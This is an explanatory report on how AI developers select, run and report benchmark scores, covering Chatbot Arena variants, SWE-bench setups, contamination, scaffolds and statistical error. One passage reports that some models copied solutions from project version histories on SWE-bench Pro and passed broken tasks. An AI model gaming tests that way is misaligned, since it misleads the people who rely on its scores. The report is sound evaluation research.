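Developers can report different benchmarks without acting in bad faith. A company that has built a model for programmers, for example, will naturally report coding tests. But readers can't correct for the selection, because they don't know what else the company ran. Agarwal and Jain (2026) note in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* that a missing score may mean the developer never ran the test, ran it and kept the result private, left it out for strategic reasons, or thought it didn't apply.

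A developer also chooses which rivals to show. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 74.1% on DeepSWE v1.1, a coding benchmark, the highest score for that test in its comparison table. The software company Vellum pointed out that Meta had reported 75.4% for its Muse Spark 1.3 earlier the same week, but OpenAI's table has no column for Meta. The timing may explain the omission, and OpenAI did include several tests on which a rival beat Astra, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Astra scored 57.2% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%.

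### Choosing the best of many variants

A developer can also choose which version of its model to report. This normally happens out of sight, but in Chatbot Arena outsiders managed to count the versions. The site shows a user two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns millions of votes into a score for each model. The method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that the chance of one model beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

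P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score of B − score of A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means that A should win about 64% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased model variants at once on Chatbot Arena under hidden names. Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 27 variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Chatbot Arena published a score only for the variant that a company chose to release. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which also competes on the site.

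Picking the top scorer raises the published figure because the winner may be better than the other variants or may have been lucky with its voters. If the variants are identical and each score has a margin of error of 20 points either way (a standard deviation of about 10), the best of two will score about 6 points too high on average through luck alone, the best of 10 about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

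Singh and colleagues entered the same Cohere model twice on Chatbot Arena. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different variants of a larger model, the scores were 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a company can exploit ordinary noise by entering many variants and keeping the one with the highest score.

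Arena has a stronger case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report in one place that their simulation shows a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and in another a gain of about 50 points from 20. Both figures can't be right for the same simulation, since adding variants can't reduce the expected maximum score. Arena also objects that the simulated spread between variants was an arbitrary choice. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, enough to raise a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to just under 52%. This bias shrinks as new votes arrive, with about half of it remaining once there are as many new votes as old ones.

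Eleven points can still change the order of closely ranked models. Arena promised to mark a score as "provisional" until the released model has 2,000 fresh votes, but only when a developer has tested more than 10 variants in parallel. This rule would have applied to Meta's 27 variants if Meta had tested them all in parallel, but not to Google's 10.

The two sides also disagree about fairness. Arena says that any developer may test as many variants as the site has room for, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that it is good to help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories and believe that only some developers knew of the option. The programmer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first response skipped the main point, that companies can enter dozens of models and publish only the best one's score. Arena's defence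 is reasonable for a user who wants to know how well a released model pleases voters, but less convincing for comparing two companies' skill at building models when one had 27 attempts and the other had one.

Developers can make the same choice on ordinary benchmarks, where no outsider counts their attempts. They can train several versions of a model and release the one that does best on the tests they plan to advertise. OpenAI discloses under its Astra tables that each score is the maximum across the model's effort settings, which control how long it works on a problem. Taking the highest score, whether across versions or settings, raises the reported result partly through luck.

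### The releases of autumn 2026

Baack and colleagues' count stops at the end of 2025, so it is unclear whether OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share more or fewer tests than they did that year. The tests have changed quickly. Of the 15 most popular benchmarks of 2025, OpenAI's Astra tables include only GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and leave out AIME, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench Verified, among others. Agarwal and Jain found in August 2026 that four leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and two Chinese developers, no longer came with scores for MMLU or the mathematics test MATH-500, and that there was no common set of benchmarks across developers.

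The Astra tables have 40 rows. Claude models have a score in 27 of them, and Google's Gemini has a score in 8 of those 27. The other 13 rows have scores only for OpenAI's models. OpenAI labels eight of the rows in the tables as internal tests. OpenAI also ran some of the Claude evaluations itself, so a rival's score in a row doesn't necessarily mean that the rival reports that test.

Baack and colleagues found no benchmarks on bias, harm or safety in their 2025 data, but OpenAI's Astra launch announcement now has six rows of results on alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its users and developers intend. Only one of those rows includes scores for another company's models.

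Companies also report achievements other than benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with three working electronic devices the models designed from scratch, two open problems about black holes they solved, and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem they produced in 30 hours. OpenAI's announcement includes new results on the gaps between prime numbers. These demonstrations are impressive, but they don't include scores that a reader could compare with a rival's.

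## When developers name the same benchmark, do they run the same test?

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 coding tasks, was one of the benchmarks developers named most often in 2025. But the companies that reported scores on it used different tools, reasoning settings, and numbers of tasks and trials.

*Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* (2026), by Benjamin Arnav, gives the fullest account of these differences. Arnav also wrote the post in which OpenAI retired the benchmark. Company documents confirm parts of the account. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* and *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* both give the number of tasks, and Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* describes a run that Arnav doesn't cover in detail. Epoch AI has recorded how many tasks several of the releases used.

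### Eleven releases, many setups

A dash in the table means that the sources in the last column don't give the number of trials.

| Date | Release | Tasks | Setup | Trials | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | OpenAI o3-mini | 477 | Public scaffold, and separately OpenAI's own tools | 5 and 4 | OpenAI |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 489 | Command line, file editor, planning tool | – | Arnav, Epoch AI |
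| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 and o4-mini | 477 | High reasoning effort | – | OpenAI |
| May 2025 | Claude 4 | 500 | No planning tool, reasoning off | – | Arnav |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 477 | – | – | Epoch AI |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 | Command line, file editor, up to 200,000 tokens of reasoning | 10 | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Apparently 500 | Command line, file tool, submit tool | 10 | Arnav |
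| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 500 | Apparently as for Claude 4 | 5 | Arnav |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 500 | Reasoning on | 25 | Arnav |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 | 500 | Maximum reasoning effort | 5 | Arnav |

OpenAI was the most consistent of the three companies. Anthropic changed something in nearly every release. Google gave few details for Gemini 2.5 but has published a separate methods document with later releases.

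Arnav's account doesn't fully match Anthropic's own notes. Arnav writes that Anthropic turned reasoning off for Claude 4, that this "seems to have carried over" to Opus 4.5, and that reasoning came back with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic's note for Sonnet 4.5, which came out between Claude 4 and Opus 4.5, lists a reasoning budget of 200,000 tokens. The note also says "no test-time compute", which presumably means that Anthropic didn't generate several solutions and submit the best one. Arnav also says that Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are the only models with comparable scores in the SWE-bench Verified table of the Opus 4.6 system card. If Opus 4.5 ran without reasoning, even those two scores are not comparable.

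Outsiders sometimes couldn't repeat a run because they lacked the tools. The software company Augment Code built an agent around Claude 3.7 Sonnet, copying the design from Anthropic's description of its own SWE-bench agent. Augment Code had to work out for itself what Anthropic's "unpublished" planning tool did, according to *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1*. Anthropic dropped the tool when it released Claude 4 that May.

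A single document can also contain two very different scores for one model. OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with a public scaffold called Agentless and 61% with OpenAI's own tools. An older model, o1, scored 48% with Agentless, so o3-mini was either nine points behind o1 or 13 points ahead, depending on which o3-mini score is used. The 61% also came from a slightly different version of o3-mini than the one OpenAI planned to launch.

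The scoring rules differed too. In the Agentless runs, OpenAI averaged only over attempts that changed the code, and counted a task as failed if none of the five attempts did. If a model made no change in three attempts, a wrong repair in one and a correct repair in another, it would score 50% on the task under this rule, but 20% under a plain average over all five attempts.

Even within one company, the same benchmark name can refer to more than one set of tasks. Anthropic's launch score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 used all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, while the *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes a separate evaluation on a "hard subset" of them.

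### How much 23 missing tasks can matter

OpenAI's 477 tasks leave out 23 of the 500. Suppose a model scores 80% on the 477, which is 381.6 tasks on average over several trials. If it would have failed all of the missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 381.6/500, or 76.3%. If it would have solved them all, its score would be 404.6/500, or 80.9%. In general, if k is the number of missing tasks that the model would have solved:

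full score = (477 × reported score + k) / 500, where k is between 0 and 23

The range is 4.6 points wide whatever the reported score. For Anthropic's 489 tasks, it is 2.2 points wide.

The ends of the range are unlikely. If the missing tasks were as hard as the rest, the model would solve about 18 of them and its full score would stay near 80%. If they were harder and it solved only half, its full score would be 78.6%. OpenAI kept the tasks it had validated on its own machines, so it had no obvious reason to leave out the hardest ones. Epoch also left out tasks for similar reasons, and this barely changed GPT-5 Mini's score.

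Still, a small difference in the task set can change which model ranks higher when scores are close. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 with a score of 74.9% on 477 tasks, the same week that Anthropic reported 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 on all 500. On the full set, GPT-5 could have scored anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. To stay ahead of Opus 4.1, it would have needed to solve about two-thirds of the 23 missing tasks. That is quite plausible for a model that solved three-quarters of the others, but we can't tell from the published scores.

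### Changes that matter less

The changes in the number of trials look worse than they are. Averaging over more trials doesn't push a score up or down on average. It only reduces the part of the error that comes from chance differences between runs. For a model that scores 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error from this source is at most:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / (500 × number of trials))

That is 1.8 points for one trial, 0.8 for five and 0.4 for 25. The true values are lower, because a model solves many tasks every time and fails others every time. Arnav also criticises Anthropic for switching between 5 and 10 trials on GPQA, but such a switch does little harm unless the company picks the number after seeing the results. Turning reasoning on is a much bigger change, because it affects how the model works.

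By early 2026, the differences between releases had become smaller than these errors. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with the OpenAI researchers Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins, says the score fell by 0.1 points from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Keenable's *In fifteen months, Claude went from fixing one in five GitHub issues*, a tally of Anthropic's published scores, says it rose by 0.52 points to 81.42%, a figure from a run with a modified prompt. Whether Opus 4.6 improved on Opus 4.5 therefore depends on which prompt a reader accepts.

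### From 64 votes to a calculator

OpenAI made larger changes to how it ran the AIME mathematics test. According to Arnav, OpenAI scored o1 by majority vote among 64 answers to each question and o3 by majority vote among 8, both without tools. By the time it tested GPT-5, it had apparently stopped voting and given the model tools.

The number of votes can matter a lot. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 60% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. If eight attempts vote and a coin flip breaks ties, the result is right about 71% of the time. With 64 attempts, it is right about 95% of the time. Voting hurts when the wrong answer is more common. If the model is right only 40% of the time, the chance of a correct result falls to 29% with eight attempts and 5% with 64.

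A strong model gives the right answer more often than any wrong one on most questions, so 64 votes will usually produce a higher score than eight. Reducing the number of votes from 64 for o1 to eight for o3 therefore probably lowered o3's score. The change made the comparison less sound, but it didn't exaggerate OpenAI's progress.

Adding tools probably had the opposite effect. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and many questions ask for a count or a sum. A model that can run code can sometimes write a short program to check every case, while a model without tools has to find a proof or do long arithmetic in text. In a footnote to its GPT-5 results, OpenAI warned readers not to directly compare AIME scores achieved with tools to those of models without tools, and said that the scores with tools showed how effectively GPT-5 uses them. Readers won't see that warning if someone copies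 the score into another table without the footnote.

### The developers' side

Arnav sympathizes with the people who run these tests. The weeks before a launch are "intense and can be chaotic", and a technical fault may ruin three of a test's ten planned trials. Because everyone else is ready to launch, the team reports an average over five trials instead of starting again.

Infrastructure problems can make it hard to run every SWE-bench task, because each one needs a working copy of an old software project with the right versions of everything the project depends on. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's use of only 477 of the 500 tasks in its o3 and o4-mini runs to such problems. Anthropic had the same problem with 11 tasks but was running all 500 three months later, so the missing tasks could be run. OpenAI also had a reason to keep its subset, since adding the other 23 tasks would have made its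 new scores comparable with Anthropic's but less comparable with its own earlier ones.

The strongest argument for different setups is that companies train models to work with particular tools. A standard scaffold may underrate a model that customers will use with its own tools, and on SWE-bench Verified the choice of scaffold alone can change a score by more than ten points. OpenAI's two scores for o3-mini were a reasonable answer to this problem, since one used the same scaffold as the other models in its chart. Arnav wants outside auditors to run both kinds of test and publish both scores.

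### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (23 February 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and urged other developers to stop too. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. Its decision had little to do with trials and subsets.

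OpenAI had at least six experienced software engineers review each of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). The most common fault, in 49 tasks, was a test that rejected correct solutions because it required a detail the task never mentioned. For example, one task asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the hidden tests try to import a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that names the function differently fails.

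In another 26 tasks, the tests check for features that the task description doesn't mention. One SymPy task describes a single bug in a function that finds roots, but the original programmers fixed three bugs together, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described bug but failed on the other two.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that a strong model had struggled with, so it isn't the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, and OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Epoch AI separately reviewed the benchmark and judged its error rate relatively low. If no model could pass any of the 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. Latent Space reports that the original SWE-bench team put the ceiling higher, at 87% to 95%.

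OpenAI's second reason was contamination, meaning that a model has seen a benchmark's problems or solutions in training. The tasks come from popular open-source projects, and developers train models on such projects' code. OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's reviewers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter, a requirement that isn't clear from the task description. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

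OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to get each model to reveal what it had memorized. One AI judge rated each reply for signs of contamination, and another checked whether GPT-5 had given too much away in the worst cases. All three models showed prior knowledge of some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash produced the correct repair for a task from its identification number alone.

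Contamination is worse for comparability than faulty tests. A test that requires an unguessable name will fail every model that wasn't trained on the answer, so by itself it favours no model. Contamination gives an advantage to whichever model has memorised more, even when one tester runs every model with the same setup. The 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved are worth 6.2 percentage points on a 500-task test, at a time when most leading models scored around 80%. The model may have solved some of them by luck. OpenAI gives examples of what each model had memorised but doesn't say how many tasks were affected for each, so readers can't adjust the scores.

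OpenAI was judging its rivals' models as well as its own, and it had created the benchmark it was abandoning. But the timing doesn't seem intended to help its own ranking. Latent Space points out that OpenAI's models were well behind on the test OpenAI recommended instead, where even Gemini 3 did better.

### The successors

That test was SWE-bench Pro, from the data company Scale AI. *OpenAI moves beyond SWE-bench Verified as coding benchmarks saturate* (Sawers, 2026) describes 1,865 tasks, split into public, held-out and commercial sets. The tasks are longer than those in SWE-bench Verified, cover several programming languages and come from a wider range of projects. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found only slight contamination, and no model could recite a complete solution.

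OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months after making it, after estimating that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks were broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which prompted another audit. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit of the whole set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

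OpenAI's estimate also means that some of the successes were suspect. If 30% of the 731 tasks are broken, about 512 are sound. The best model's score of 80.3% is 587 tasks, so it must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks had weak tests that accepted incomplete repairs. A model could also have guessed the missing details or found the answer somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

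Developers have probably reported SWE-bench Pro a little more uniformly than its predecessor, though the evidence is thin. OpenAI uses the 731 public tasks. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it validated its own setup by reproducing OpenAI's published numbers for GPT-5.4, running the model in OpenAI's own coding agent, Codex CLI. This supports OpenAI's numbers, but doesn't make them comparable with a score that another company got from a different agent. Hyrax (2026), a software company's blog, notes that Anthropic and Z.ai also used SWE-bench Pro scores in their 2026 releases, including 77.8% for Claude Mythos Preview.

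Terminal-Bench, which tests how well an agent completes tasks on a computer's command line, was in launch announcements by May 2025, when Anthropic's *Claude 4* reported a score of 43.2% for Claude Opus 4. The benchmark's public ranking lists both the agent and the model for each result. This is clearly better than listing only the model, but developers can still choose different agents for their own announcements.

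## How much do differences in setup change a score?

Changing the setup can move a model's score by less than one point or by more than 30. On tests that need a scaffold, the scaffold has produced the largest changes, followed by how the tester accesses the model, and then by the memory and processing power available to the model. On simple question-and-answer tests, the prompt makes little difference to current models' scores.

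### Scaffolds

Epoch AI found that switching the scaffold on SWE-bench Verified changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by up to 15%. Epoch doesn't say whether these are percentage points, but they probably are. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) interprets them that way, and an earlier review for Epoch seems to use percentages in the same sense. That review, *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), credited good scaffolds with gains of "up to 20%", based on GPT-4o rising from 23% to 33.2%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 62.3% to 70.2%, and DeepSeek R1 from 33% to 57.6%. Those gains are about 10, 8 and 25 percentage points, which roughly fit "up to 20%", whereas the relative gains are 44%, 13% and 75%.

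Part of the effect comes from the tools and message formats that companies train their models to use. Brand and Denain found that some models failed tasks because they repeatedly failed to call the tools in Epoch's scaffold. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (2026) tested this explanation on gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's small open-weight model. When the researchers gave the model the tools and message format it knew from training, its scores on SWE-bench Verified and AIME 2025 matched OpenAI's within the margin of error. They attribute a 36-point gap between the larger gpt-oss-120b's published score and its score on a public ranking to the same mismatch in tools and message format, though the scores they matched were for the smaller model.

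Changing the scaffold can also reverse a ranking. CAIS ran SWE-bench Pro with Terminus-2, a scaffold that gives every model a command line as its only tool. It also ran OpenAI's models in OpenAI's own Codex CLI.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex CLI | Developer's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5 | 54.7 | 57.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3 | 50.7 | 54.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.7 | – | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4 | 52.1 | 52.4 |
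| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51.4 | – | 51.6 |

GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the developers' figures but trails it by 6.2 points when both run in Terminus-2, a shared scaffold. Neither ranking is definitive, because the developers' figures come from two different setups and Terminus-2 lacks the tools OpenAI built for its models. For the older GPT-5, CAIS found a 25-point gap between the two scaffolds.

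Most scaffold changes affect scores much less than this. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three widely used scaffolds (also called harnesses), then repeated the runs unchanged. Where the data could bound the difference between two scaffolds, it was at most 2 to 5 points. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one. The exceptions depended on the model. The OpenCode scaffold trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

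Scaffolds that companies sell as products don't always do better than plain ones. METR, a research non-profit, normally tests models with simple general-purpose scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these with two commercial products on time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Claude Code gave Claude Opus 4.5 no detectable advantage over METR's scaffold, and neither did Codex for GPT-5.

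A scaffold effect of several points matters more when the models being compared have similar scores. *ShellBench* (2026) tested 18 models in five scaffolds. The best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart in the same scaffold, while the best and worst scaffolds were typically 8.3 points apart for the same model. Among the five highest-scoring models, however, the gap between models was only 7.9 points and the gap between scaffolds was 9.6. Choosing models because they scored well makes them look similar, but developers compare models of this kind in launch tables. *Harness-Bench* (2026) found gaps of 5.0 to 9.5 points between scaffolds for nine models, and 39.2 points for a tenth, Qwen. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), however, ran three leading models in three scaffold settings and got the same ranking each time.

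Stronger models aren't reliably less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) recorded a prediction that they would be less sensitive, then tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks such as web research and reading files, but the prediction failed. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 had a gap of 28 points between its best and worst scaffolds, the largest in the study, while GPT-5.5 had a gap of 6. The 28-point gap excludes attempts affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 if those attempts count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had different tools, which may account for some of the difference.

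A small average difference between setups can hide large effects in opposite directions. Arjmandi (*Harness or Model?*, 2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 coding tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one, and the overall scores differed by only 1.25 points. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower on the 61 tasks set in existing codebases and about 24 points higher on the 19 contest problems. With so few contest problems, the true lead there could be anywhere from 3 to 45 points. Even so, two companies that each pick the better scaffold for a given test could gain quite different amounts.

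### How the tester reaches the model

Most testers send requests to a model through an API, a programming interface provided by a company. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on tau-bench, a test of simulated customer service, between the API of the Chinese developer MiniMax and the standard format. MiniMax (2025) attributes the gap to discarded reasoning. Its M2 model reasons between tool uses and works best when the software sends its earlier reasoning back at every step, but OpenAI's widely used Chat Completions format had no place for that reasoning, so many testers' software dropped it. On Tau², a newer version of tau-bench, M2 scored 87 with its earlier reasoning and 64 without it. Without it, M2 also lost 12.6 points on the web-browsing test BrowseComp, 7.8 on GAIA and only 2.2 on SWE-bench Verified. MiniMax has since added a field for the reasoning to its own version of the standard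 format, so using that format no longer has to lower the score.

Any company can host an open-weight model, which further complicates comparisons. Epoch AI ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts, kept everything else the same and averaged four runs. Every model's score varied with the host. Some hosts refused requests when they received too many, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised maximum length. gpt-oss-120b needs room for more than 32,000 tokens on this test, and several hosts had limits too low to use. Requests that went to Amazon Bedrock through the reseller OpenRouter lost their reasoning setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

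Hosts had noticeably more trouble with GLM-4.6, which was new, than with the established Qwen3. This is a problem for independent testers, who want to publish results soon after a release. In the experiment, Epoch counted a request as a wrong answer if it still failed after three retries. In its regular testing, Epoch clears such errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment overstates the errors in its own rankings. A less careful tester could publish scores that include these errors, which would then affect any index that uses the scores.

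Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, found similar problems after users complained of odd benchmark results. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these results to the wrong sampling settings. Moonshot now enforces the correct settings on its own API. It later compared its service with other hosts, found "widespread" differences, and released tests that hosts and users can run to check for faults. A full check takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight AI chips each.

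Hosts may also store a model's numbers at lower precision, which makes it cheaper to run. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 services that offer gpt-oss-120b. The six with reduced precision scored 5.5 points lower on the mathematics test MATH-500 and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025, where 9 points is less than three of the 30 questions. *Twice as Fast, Until It Isn't* (2026) surveyed published results on reduced precision and found that many of the reported losses were smaller than the benchmarks' sampling error.

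### Memory and processing power

An agent's score can also depend on the computer it works on. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reported that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official ranking, and that as many as 6% of tasks were failing for technical reasons. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system shut down a task the moment it exceeded that amount, while the system behind the official ranking let tasks exceed it briefly.

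Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, with the same scaffold and tasks, under six resource settings, from strictly enforced limits to no limit. Across this range, technical failures fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the model's score rose by 6 points. As resources rose to three times the recommended amount, technical failures fell to 2.1%, but the change in score was within the noise because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between that setting and no limit, failures fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, so the model must have been solving tasks it couldn't solve before.

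Resource limits can also favour one model over another. In one task, which involves fitting a Bayesian network (a type of statistical model), some models start by installing many data-science packages. Under a tight memory limit, they run out of memory before they write any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves, which takes much less memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic ran 227 of the benchmark's problems ten times each and found that five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Outside Anthropic, *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found that lifting memory and time limits raised scores by roughly 5–10%. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leads below 3 points on agentic coding tests unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

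### Prompts and temperature

Epoch AI's scores for gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% across prompts and temperatures, but the differences were not significant. Six points on that test is about 12 questions. Epoch notes that prompts used to matter more, before models learned to reason at length.

Temperature can still matter when a model works as an agent. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), the open coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks at its recommended temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at 0. Another model, Devstral-2, scored about the same at both of its temperature settings (63.5% and 63.8%).

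### How much of a gap can be luck?

Scores vary even between runs with the same setup. Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each one ten times on all 500 tasks. For each combination, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't remove the variation, because small rounding differences in the computer's arithmetic can still change a word. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens and then wrote "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the model then put its fix in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it looked through more of the code and succeeded.

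Averaging several runs reduces the effect of this kind of luck on the score. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that a tester needs about nine runs of each model to detect a 2-point difference reliably, and 36 to detect a 1-point difference.

A score depends partly on which questions the benchmark happens to contain, and repeated runs can't remove that element of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. If a model attempts each of n questions once and answers a share p correctly, the standard error (SE) of its score is then √(p(1 − p)/n).

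For two models tested independently, the errors combine. The gap must exceed the following amount to be significant at the 95% level, which means that two equally good models would show so large a gap less than 5% of the time:

minimum gap = 1.96 × √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

At scores near 80%, the standard error is 2.8 points on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions and 1.8 points on SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks. Two models therefore need to be about 8 points apart on GPQA Diamond, or 5 points apart on SWE-bench Verified, to be statistically distinguishable. These minimum gaps shrink as scores approach 100%, but so do the differences between models. Near 96%, the minimum gap on GPQA Diamond is about 4 points, but the top two models in Artificial Analysis's ranking are one point apart.

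Running every model in the same scaffold doesn't solve this problem. In the archived SWE-bench Verified ranking from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, the models ranked 21st to 32nd scored between 78.2% and 82.0%. All but one used the same scaffold, but by the 5-point standard their scores are too close to tell any two of them apart.

### Comparing models question by question

The 8-point and 5-point minimums assume that the two models' errors are unrelated. When both models take the same questions, they tend to find the same ones hard, so part of the luck affects both equally and cancels out. Miller's formula for a paired comparison takes this into account through r, the correlation between the two models' results on individual questions:

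SE of the gap = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

In an invented example, models A and B each attempt 500 tasks once, and A scores 82% to B's 79%. These scores can come from very different results on individual tasks.

| | Similar models | Less similar models |
|---|---|---|
| Both solve the task | 380 | 350 |
| Only A solves it | 30 | 60 |
| Only B solves it | 15 | 45 |
| Neither solves it | 75 | 45 |
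| A's lead, with 95% margin | 3.0 ± 2.6 points | 3.0 ± 4.0 points |

Only the tasks that one model solves and the other doesn't help show which model is better. Model A's lead is significant if it wins 30 of 45 such tasks, but not if it wins 60 of 105. A reader who sees only the scores of 82% and 79% can't tell which case applies.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) reports paired comparisons for more than 100,000 pairs of models. On many benchmarks, the standard error of the gap was about the same as that of a single model's score, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' scores. At that correlation, pairing lowers the minimum gap from 8 points to about 5.6 on GPQA Diamond, and from 5 to about 3.5 on SWE-bench Verified. Averaging repeated attempts can lower it further. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the minimum gap between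 two models scoring near 50% is 11 points in an ordinary comparison, 8 in a paired one, and 2 to 4 in a paired comparison with averaging.

A paired comparison needs each model's result on every question. Some public rankings release these results, which is how Wang got the data, and Epoch AI publishes its GPQA Diamond logs. Developers' launch tables usually give only totals, so a company that copies a rival's score from one can't make a paired comparison. A list of question numbers marked right or wrong would be enough, and it wouldn't reveal the questions on a secret test.

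Pairing deals only with luck. If A had a better scaffold than B, a paired test would make readers more confident that A's score was really higher, but they still wouldn't know whether the model or the scaffold was responsible.

### Do developers' own scores hold up?

Developers' scores on GPQA Diamond mostly don't differ widely from independent ones, despite the many ways to change a score. Epoch AI compared these eight pairs of scores.

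| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Epoch's standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 |

The Mistral score came from an outside tester whose result the company endorsed. Of the seven scores that developers reported themselves, six are higher than Epoch's, and the average difference across the seven is 1.1 points. That difference may be due to chance or a slight advantage from better elicitation, but it is much too small to explain the 13-point gap between Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1. The results agree well even though the developers chose their own prompts and settings without coordination.

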